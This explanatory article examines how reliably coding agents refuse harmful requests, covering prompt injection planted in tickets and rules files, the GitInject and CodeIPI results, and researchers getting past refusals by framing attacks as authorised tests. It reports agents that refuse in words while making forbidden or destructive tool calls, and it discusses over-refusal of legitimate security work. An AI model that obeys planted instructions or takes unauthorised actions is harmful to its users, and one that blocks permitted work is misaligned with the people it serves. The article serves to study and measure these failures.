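# How reliably coding agents refuse harmful requests in repositories and terminals

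## What is a coding agent, and what does it mean for one to refuse?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by repeatedly reading files, editing them and running commands until the job looks finished. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, write tests and update old code. An agent usually has the same access as the person who started it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. An agent that carries out a harmful request can therefore delete files or steal passwords, while a chatbot could only produce harmful text.

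Developers train these models to refuse, which means declining a harmful request or a harmful step within a harmless one. Telling whether an agent has refused is harder than it sounds. The reason is easiest to see by starting with a job in which nothing goes wrong.

### One ticket, step by step

Suppose a user types "fix this ticket". A ticket is a written bug report or feature request, often from someone the user has never met. In this one, someone reports that an invoicing program prints every date one day late.

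Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in OpenAI's agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a long text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to carry out one action, such as running a command or writing a file. The harness carries out the action, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model stops asking for tool calls, and one request can involve hundreds of them. The accumulated text is the model's context. For the invoice bug, it fills up roughly like this:

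| Step | What enters the context | Who wrote it | What authority it should carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | General instructions, list of tools | The companies behind the model and harness | The most, within the model maker's fixed rules |
| | The project's rules file | Whoever maintains the project | Borrowed from the user, for how to work on this project |
| | "Fix this ticket" | The user | The user's own: it sets the task |
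| Agent reads the ticket | The bug report and its comments | The ticket's author, perhaps a stranger | Describes the problem, but sets no unrelated tasks |
| Agent opens files | Code and comments | Past contributors | Relevant comments guide the edit |
| Agent runs the tests | Passes, failures, error messages | Programs | Evidence about the code, no right to give orders |
| Agent edits the date code | Its own edit and a confirmation | The model and the harness | None |
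| Agent reruns the tests and reports | New test results | Programs | Evidence again |

A rules file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness gives the model as standing instructions. By the end, the user has written three words of a context that may be many thousands of words long.

### Whose instructions count

The right-hand column follows rules that the developers publish. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, the developer who built the application, the user, and defaults that context can override. Tool output and quoted text come last and have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for Anthropic's models. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it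 and users, but treats documents and tool results as information, even when they contain commands. Claude may reasonably believe the output of a well-established programming tool without having to follow instructions in it.

A coding agent that never followed instructions in tool output couldn't do its job, because the ticket telling it what to do arrives as tool output. OpenAI handles this through delegation. A user who asks for a new feature implicitly wants the agent to follow the project's AGENTS and README files and any relevant code comments. OpenAI says the agent should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. OpenAI also considers an AGENTS.md file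 in the current folder more trustworthy than a stray text file among the user's downloads.

Attackers can exploit that extra trust. In a small test, *GitInject* (2026) planted harmful instructions in an automated workflow that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on proposed code changes. All twenty reworded versions placed in the project's rules file succeeded, while twenty other versions with the same goals, placed in the description of the proposed change, all failed. The test covered one model and one workflow, with one run per version, and it can't separate the model's judgement from the way the workflow presented each text.

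### Three ways harm gets in

Sometimes the user intends harm, for instance when asking for a program that steals passwords. The agent then has to refuse the person it is supposed to obey.

Sometimes a harmful request comes from a prompt injection, an instruction that a third party hides in material the agent reads while doing its user's task, such as the ticket about invoice dates. In that case the user is a potential victim, and the agent can ignore the hidden instruction and still finish the task.

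Sometimes nobody has asked for anything harmful, and the only thing for the agent to refuse is its own next step. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to clean a folder and loses data. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working.

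OpenAI divides the risks a little differently. The *Model Spec* treats harmful instructions from users and developers as one category, but groups models misled by a third party with models that have misunderstood their task. For judging reliability, it seems better to separate misled models from mistaken ones, because an attacker can reword a planted instruction until some version works, whereas nobody is trying to cause a misunderstanding. The categories can also overlap. A user may paste in a page without reading it closely, so that a stranger's instruction arrives inside the user's own message. OpenAI wants the model to check with the user before acting on it.

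In all three cases, the harm may lie in a single action deep in a long run. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels whole runs as safe or unsafe, and separately records where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what damage followed. The paper notes that for Codex, the decisive event can be one command, one edit or one software installation.

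### Declining in words and declining in deeds

A chat model refuses by writing that it won't help and leaving out the harmful text, but an agent can write the same refusal and still take the harmful action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and server administration, then asked for things that the rules in those fields forbid. All six sometimes refused in writing and made the forbidden tool call in the same run. GPT-5.2 had the worst result, under instructions that encouraged tool use, when 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7%. Server administration, the field closest to coding, was among the hardest. Under neutral instructions, only 21% of runs there were free of forbidden calls on average.

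Cartagena and Teixeira checked only the final message for a refusal, so in some of these runs the model may have acted first and declined afterwards. They note the same pattern in AgentHarm, an older benchmark of harmful agent tasks, where a model could refuse after running several tools. Stopping halfway is better than finishing, but the agent may by then have broken the project or copied a password.

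A model can also refuse in writing while still calling a tool, or skip the tool and still give harmful help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven small open models with a tool for fetching web pages. The models wrote a refusal alongside 34% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. One model, Mistral-7B, usually didn't call the tool, but in about 65% of those runs it gave a harmful answer from memory. A coding agent could similarly decline to run a destructive command but print it for the user to run.

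When a ticket contains planted instructions, the agent may do the legitimate part and skip the rest. This is often the best result, but a scorer that searches for phrases of refusal would miss it. The agent may skip the planted part without recognising it as an attack, or it may recognise it and warn the user. Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI*, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks with instructions planted in tickets, comments and project files, counts explicit warnings separately. GPT-4.1 resisted 34 of 35 planted instructions and mentioned none of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 31 and flagged one. The other three models, all older, flagged nothing. Inspect Evals interprets the silence as a failure to recognise the attack, though a model could also recognise an attack and not report it. Either way, the user isn't warned, and the planted instruction stays in place for the next agent to read.

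Training probably explains part of the gap between what models say and what they do. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls, and the company added tools later. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The versions with tools also named specific tools, and this difference in wording may account for some of the gap. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when tools are present, models internally retain much of the information that a request is harmful but turn it into refusal less robustly. Much of the change appears as soon as tools are available, before anyone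 tells the model to use them.

Cartagena and Teixeira, Nawal and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues tested models with at most a handful of tools, not full coding agents. Their percentages therefore don't apply directly to coding agents, but the basic worry does. OpenAI reported chat-based safety tests for GPT-5.3-Codex but said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a coding model.

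### Four rates and ten invented runs

Researchers mostly report some version of these measures:

- Refusal rate: the share of harmful requests that the agent declines.
- Over-refusal: the share of permitted requests that it declines.
- Attack success rate: the share of attempts in which it carries out a planted instruction.
- Alert rate: the share of runs in which it tells the user that something looks suspicious.

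Here are ten invented runs of one agent.

| Run | User's request | Planted instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | No | Declines and takes no action |
| 2 | Harmful | No | Declines and takes no action |
| 3 | Harmful | No | Writes a refusal, but runs the harmful command |
| 4 | Harmful | No | Completes one harmful step, then declines |
| 5 | Permitted | No | Fixes the bug |
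| 6 | Permitted | No | Declines to check the user's own code for weaknesses |
| 7 | Permitted | Yes | Fixes the bug, ignores the planted text, says nothing |
| 8 | Permitted | Yes | Same as run 7 |
| 9 | Permitted | Yes | Same as run 7 |
| 10 | Permitted | Yes | Fixes the bug, obeys the planted text, then warns the user |

The agent's refusal rate is 4 out of 4 judging only by its messages, but 2 out of 4 judging by its actions. Its over-refusal rate is 1 out of 6. The attack success rate is 1 out of 4, which looks fairly good. The alert rate across the planted runs is also 1 out of 4. This looks poor, and it is worse than it looks because the only warning came after the damage.

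An agent that completes fewer tasks may also have fewer chances to obey planted instructions, which can make resistance rates hard to compare. In *CodeIPI*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both resisted 30 of 35 planted instructions, but GPT-4o completed 73% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 44%.

Runs in which an agent calls no tools are hard to score. Under neutral instructions in *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21–33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of that lead to Claude making no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls 11–24% of the time. I'd be wary of that second comparison because most calls to a data tool counted as forbidden, so excluding the runs without calls also excludes most of the successful refusals.

 

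Testing an agent on benign requests as well as harmful ones helps show whether it is refusing harm or just using tools less often. Gupta and colleagues found that Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and that all of those calls were unsafe. But it also called tools on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so its low rate of harm partly reflects lower tool use in general.

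Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) counts data as stolen only if it reaches a dummy server, and separately scores whether the agent flagged the planted text, warned the user or refused. *CodeIPI* cuts off the network and counts an attempt to send the data as a successful attack. An agent that tried to send a secret and failed would therefore pass the first test but fail the second.

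### Model and harness

That difference matters because the harness can block harmful actions that the model attempts. The harness supplies the model's tools, instructions and permissions. It may also include checks on inputs and actions, a sandbox (an environment that limits what the agent can reach) or prompts for user approval. In *Mind the GAP*, rules that blocked forbidden tool calls reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, but the models attempted such calls about as often as before. The samples were too small to detect a change of less than about 10 percentage points.

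The harness also affects what the model attempts. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences telling GPT-5.2 to verify that each action was authorised, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. Sentences that encouraged tool use lowered that share to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share varied less, between 74% and 95%. A refusal rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness and may differ in another. The *CodeIPI* results above, for example, come from runs with a defensive instruction.

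## Which requests should a coding agent refuse?

Every refusal rate depends on which requests are counted as harmful. Few people would dispute that a request to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is harmful. Most security work is harder to classify because defenders and attackers do much the same things. Both search code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break in, scan networks to see which machines respond, and take malicious programs apart to learn how they work. Researchers call requests for such work dual-use.

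Often the only difference between a legitimate request and a harmful one is permission. A company may hire a penetration tester to attack its systems and report the weak points, while the same attack without the company's consent may be a crime. The agent usually can't check a user's claim to have permission. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who told Claude Code that they were a Wikipedia security engineer and asked it to test changes to the login system. Claude Code declined because it couldn't verify the claim. This was correct because the researchers had cast the user as an attacker, but Claude Code would presumably have refused a real Wikipedia engineer too.

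Asking for documents doesn't help much because anyone can easily forge them, as Jones and colleagues point out. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

### Judging the target as well as the request

Jones and colleagues, at the AI security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, think agents rely too heavily on how a request is worded. A web address in a prompt is weak evidence of what system the agent will act on. A developer may run a harmless practice copy under a famous site's name, and a live system may sit behind an address that looks like a test machine. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can check the target itself instead of relying on the user's description. Under their framework, the agent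 first examines the target to work out what kind of system it is, then decides whether to refuse based on what it found and what the user said.

The framework sorts targets into three groups. Red targets belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, and the agent should always refuse to attack them. Green targets are obvious practice systems, such as the servers in hacking competitions, and the agent should always help. Everything else is yellow, and whether the agent should help depends on context. The researchers acknowledge that most real security work is yellow, and they leave those cases for policymakers, security professionals and AI companies to work out.

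Examining the target is also not enough to decide whether to refuse. An agent that correctly recognises a bank's live website still doesn't know whether the bank hired the user to test it. Under a strict red rule, the agent would refuse to help a hospital's own security team, which may need the help more than most.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) weighs how much a request would help an attack against how much it would help a defence. It criticises earlier public benchmarks for labelling prompts safe or unsafe without enough justification. Judging content doesn't require proof of who is asking, but it can miss a harmful purpose that no single request reveals. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability) out of Claude Fable 5.1 and reported eleven possible breaches.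 In ten of them, according to Anthropic, the policy allowed each individual request. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, though only with help from a less capable model.

### What eight models did

Jones and colleagues built 29 challenges around websites in the red sectors to see whether agents investigate before they decide. They tested eight models, all in OpenAI's Codex harness with full autonomy. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

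The easiest challenges used bare practice pages with obvious flaws. Some runs presented these harmless pages under a real site's address, and there a refusal was a mistake. The researchers combined skill and willingness into one score:

Utility = share of flaws found × (1 − refusal rate)

A model that always refuses scores zero, however skilled it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%, but the researchers attribute this to a general tendency not to refuse security tasks rather than to better judgement.

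The medium challenges placed detailed vulnerable pages inside real production websites. The agent should have noticed that the site was live and refused. The table leaves out Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B, which often failed because they lacked basic agent skills.

| Model | Refused on harmless practice pages (lower is better) | Refused on live sites (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
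| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both tests backwards. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this. When the researchers asked models afterwards why they had gone ahead, the models most often cited language that made the job sound like an authorised test. The paper reports that changing how the request describes the job, or how the target appears, reliably gets around refusals without making the job any less harmful.

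Even GPT-5.2 mostly refused without examining the target, and only 13 of its 62 refusals came after it had seen evidence that the site was live. Across all eight models, just 18 of 800 runs followed the intended sequence of examining the target, recognising a production site and refusing.

On the hardest challenges, agents had to plan a security assessment of an unmodified public website, without attacking it. Six of the eight models never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time. Recognizing the sites as real wasn't the main obstacle, since the models did so in 44% to 98% of cases in a separate check. In 69% of their explanations for complying, they cited a defensive purpose that the prompt didn't mention, though explanations given after the fact may not reflect the real cause. It is debatable whether planning an assessment deserves the same refusal as carrying it out, so the results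 on the medium challenges seem like the stronger evidence against these models.

### Three ordinary cases

AI companies can't leave most security work undecided, because their products have to do something with every request. Anthropic published four categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026:

- **Prohibited:** writing or improving malware, building ransomware, knocking services offline. Attackers gain far more from these than defenders do.
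- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Professionals do such work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
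- **Benign:** debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing how malware works.

Applied to some everyday requests, the two schemes give these answers:

| Request | Gray Swan framework | Anthropic's categories for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the security flaws in my online shop's code" | Yellow | Low-risk or high-risk, depending on how hard the flaws are to find |
| "This package we installed looks malicious. What does it do?" | No website for the agent to examine | Benign |
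| "We run this hospital's booking site. Try to break in" | Red | High-risk dual use |

Anthropic's scheme is hard to apply to the online shop because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. With the suspicious package, the answer could change halfway through the job. The scheme treats explaining what malware does as benign but prohibits debugging it, so an analyst who asks the agent to get a crashing sample running again might be blocked.

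Both schemes would stop the hospital request at first. The Gray Swan rule has no exception for an authorised tester, but Anthropic can grant one through the verification programme described below.

### Classifiers and fallback

Anthropic uses both the main model and classifiers to make these decisions. Classifiers are separate AI systems that label requests and responses as allowed or not. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block.

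When a request is blocked, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which answers instead. This is called fallback. Anthropic says it tells users whenever this happens and that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal.

Fallback makes refusal harder to measure. A user who asks Fable 5.1 for help with an attack may get an answer, a refusal from Opus 4.8 or something in between, and the final reply alone doesn't show which safeguard was responsible. The classifiers triggered consistently across Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for such tasks than Opus 4.8. After a fallback, resistance to any instructions planted in the project also depends on Opus 4.8's defences.

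OpenAI combines refusal training with its own classifiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards on, and 2.0% with those safeguards off. This suggests that nearly all the resistance to these requests came from the model's own training.

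### Checking the user instead

Under verified-access programmes, whether an agent refuses a request depends partly on the account that sends it. When OpenAI launched its programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, CyberScoop reported three levels, from the ordinary GPT-5.5 to a more permissive version for specialised work such as penetration testing. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from general models for work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

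On the same test of advanced requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% under Blue. Blue can still be useful despite this low score, because the test consists of the kinds of offensive work that Red is meant for. GPT-5.6-Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

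Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 6, 2026:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review in collaboration with the US government |

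Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent remain off limits in every tier.

An individual applicant must prove their identity and describe their work. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, needs more evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is much better than trusting a claim in a prompt, but Anthropic still relies on the team's word about each target. An independent researcher must apply for Red Team Access through an organisation. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is causing delays.

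### How the line moved in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers covering a broad range of offensive security work. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

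Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

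Anthropic then loosened its restrictions with Claude Opus 5, in July, by allowing all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It continued to block such searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that most users install. Fable 5.1 came with the same rule in September. Anthropic argues that people with the source code are more often defenders, and that attackers more often have only the compiled program.

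A classifier can apply this rule more easily than one about how hard a flaw is to find, because the type of file is visible from the start. For the online shop, the answer becomes a clear yes. But the rule is a rough proxy, because attackers can also read open-source code, and defenders sometimes need to inspect a supplier's program without its source code. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for the searches it still blocks.

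OpenAI became more cautious over the same period. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to show that a flaw is real.

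### What the caution costs

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, including those for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom probably do little security work. If 3% of sessions involved security and the classifiers flagged every one of them, the overall figure could still be under 5%. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* notes that the classifiers are meant to catch vulnerability hunting and can't determine whether the user is a defender.

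In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), security experts complained that Fable 5's protections were "so aggressive as to be the source of humor in the cyber ...". They also objected to the export controls, arguing that other models could review code for flaws in a similar way. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

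Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned of similar problems in *Path to Astra* (2026). It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, which programmers use to build the model into their own software, the task stops. OpenAI gave no estimate of how often the safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

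Anthropic replied to the complaints by saying that it blocks some harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin. If the classifiers also block requests that merely resemble harmful ones, a user who gets slightly past them will probably receive only harmless help. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and said it had accepted users' frustration so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

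This is a reasonable argument for blocking exploit development, where a single miss could do serious damage. It is weaker for vulnerabilities that older models can find, since a determined attacker can use those models instead. Anthropic seems to have partly accepted this when it began allowing source-code searches.

False positives have also become less common. Anthropic tested its classifiers on real security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 that another model had labelled purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Anthropic's verification programme now covers newer models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but Anthropic still warns approved users that they may run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

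## Do coding agents refuse when their own user asks for harm?

Coding agents usually refuse plainly malicious requests. In tests Anthropic published in September 2026, four recent Claude models ran as coding agents without any outside safeguards and refused 84% to 91% of requests that the company's rules prohibit. Agents seem to refuse less reliably when a user describes a series of ordinary technical steps without saying what the steps accomplish together.

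### Anthropic's Claude Code test

The figures come from a 122-prompt test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Half of the prompts break Anthropic's usage policy, for instance by asking for malware, code that knocks a website offline, or software that monitors someone without their consent. The agent should refuse all of these. The other 61 sound sensitive but are permitted, such as requests to map a network, test a website for vulnerabilities, or interpret the output of a penetration test.

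Each model had the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt, and Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs per model. Anthropic left out the additional safeguards that may surround the released product, such as the classifiers described in the previous section, so the results show how the model behaves without them. They apply equally to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The run counts in this table are calculated from Anthropic's percentages.

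| Model | Refused prohibited requests | Prohibited runs not refused, of 610 | Helped with permitted requests | Permitted runs without help, of 610 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 59 | 98.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 100 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 57 | 96.9% | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 57 | 99.0% | 6 |

Anthropic reports only whether the model refused, so a run without a refusal didn't necessarily end in working malware. Anthropic also doesn't explain in the card how the graders treated runs where the model started the work and then declined, or said it was declining but still gave useful help. Mythos 5.1 did the latter in one of Anthropic's chat tests on election abuse, where it repeatedly declined to build a list of supporters with fabricated identities but described how someone could construct one.

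Some of the 59 runs would presumably have triggered a classifier in the released Fable 5.1, since the classifiers are designed to block malware, among other things. The test can't show how many.

### How precise is 90.3%?

The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of independent observations. With p = 0.903 and n = 610, the margin is about ±2 percentage points. But ten runs of the same prompt aren't really ten independent observations, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. If every prompt produced the same result all ten times, the repeats would add no information. The true sample would be the 61 prompts, and the margin would be about ±7 points.

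The right margin lies between these extremes and depends on the correlation, r, between two runs of the same prompt. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9r, where 9 is the number of repeats after the first run. A correlation of 0.5 would give a margin of about ±5.5 points.

This correlation also affects how much a malicious user gains by retrying. The 59 runs without a refusal could have come from about six prompts that Mythos 5.1 never refuses. In that case, retrying wouldn't help most malicious users, and Anthropic could look for what those six prompts have in common. Or the model could fail to refuse each prompt about one time in ten. A user who sent the same request ten times would then have a 64% chance of getting past the refusal at least once (1 − 0.903¹⁰). Both patterns produce the same 90.3% refusal rate. Anthropic could help readers distinguish them by publishing how many prompts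 the model refused in all ten runs.

The uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 differ by about two runs out of 610, which is negligible. Opus 5 is 6.7 points below Mythos 5.1, a gap of about 41 runs. That difference looks real if all the runs are independent, which gives a margin of about ±4 points, but it could easily be chance if only the prompts are independent, which widens the margin to about ±12 points.

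Comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually narrow that margin. Every model received the same 61 prompts, and a prompt that one Claude model fails to refuse is probably harder for the others too. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt cancels out this shared difficulty. In symbols, the variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

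and the last term, the covariance, is large when the models fail on the same prompts.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 always fails on six prompts and Opus 5 always fails on the same six plus four more, which would give almost exactly the refusal rates in the table. Comparing only the totals gives a margin of ±12 points on the gap, while a prompt-by-prompt comparison gives about ±6. But the whole difference would come from four prompts, and all four would favour the same model by chance one time in eight. If the two models failed on entirely different prompts, the prompt-by-prompt comparison wouldn't reduce the margin at all.

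These margins don't account for the choice of prompts. Sixty-one requests can't represent everything a malicious user might ask for, and the test repeats each request unchanged, whereas a real user could reword a refused request.

### Is the extra help worth the missed refusals?

Opus 5 refused the fewest prohibited requests in the table and helped with the most permitted ones. In Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 with other models, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests least often and helped with dual-use and benign security tasks most often.

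Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, showed the opposite pattern when Anthropic tested it in April 2026. It refused 96.7% of malicious requests but helped with only 92.8% of permitted ones, according to *Claude Code*, a web page that reproduces figures from the system card. It therefore complied with about a third as many malicious requests as Mythos 5.1 later did, but failed to help with more than four times as many permitted ones. These ratios are rough because Anthropic has since updated the test.

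Whether Opus 5's balance is worse than Mythos 5.1's depends on how many users mean harm. Suppose, for illustration, an agent receives 100,000 security requests and one in a thousand is malicious. The real share is unknown.

| | Malicious requests not refused, of 100 | Permitted requests without help, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | about 10 | about 1,600 |
| Opus 5 | about 16 | about 330 |

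Under this assumption, Opus 5 would fail to refuse about six more malicious requests and would help with about 1,300 more legitimate ones. Someone who thinks a single piece of ransomware can shut down a hospital will prefer Mythos 5.1, while someone who thinks the malicious users would turn to another model will prefer Opus 5. A single prompt could also change the numbers on the right considerably. Mythos 5.1 failed to help in only ten permitted runs, which is how many failures one mishandled prompt would produce if it failed every time.

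Better refusal doesn't always make a model less helpful. In April, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, scored 80.9% on refusal and 97.5% on helpfulness, and Mythos 5 later scored higher on both. However, Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 with an extra reminder in its file tool and Mythos Preview without one, so the April results reflect differences in the harness as well as the models. Anthropic reported at Sonnet 5's launch that it refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Mythos 5 matches Sonnet 5's refusal rate in the table above while helping more often, which suggests that at least some of Sonnet 5's over-refusal was avoidable.

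Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models on November 9, so the 90.3% figure is for a model that is now one version old.

### The ranking changes with the task

Anthropic also tests its models as computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its graphical interface as well as its command line. The test's 112 harmful tasks, run in a sandbox, involve surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. The models again ran without the production safeguards.

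| Model | Refused in Claude Code | Refused in computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 moved from last place to first. It leads Mythos 5.1 by the equivalent of nine of the 112 tasks, or about 8 points. If each task counts as one observation, the margin of error on that gap is also about ±8 points, so the lead is only just larger than chance would explain. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic tested the Mythos models only with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, but averaged the results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 over runs with and without it.

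Still, if models simply differed in how cautious they were, their order should have stayed roughly the same. A model's caution seems more likely to depend on the subject. Opus 5 may have learned to be more permissive with security work, where many alarming requests come from professionals, and stricter about spying on people or spreading harmful content, where innocent explanations are rarer. A company choosing a coding agent should therefore give little weight to a refusal rate measured on a different kind of task.

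Refusal seems most complete when the harmful purpose is obvious. Anthropic tested models on two simulated social media campaigns, one meant to discourage people from voting for a candidate and the other to inflame divisions within a country, and reports that the fully trained models refused to take part. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training did take part, and earned median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 for how well it ran the campaigns. Since the model has the skills to run them, the refusals come from its training.

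OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests involving fraud and the planning of violent attacks. On difficult requests from real use and human testers, OpenAI found that Astra responded more safely to the harmful ones and refused fewer of the harmless ones. The overview gives no percentages for either result, so readers can't tell whether the improvement was large or whether Astra refuses more often than Claude.

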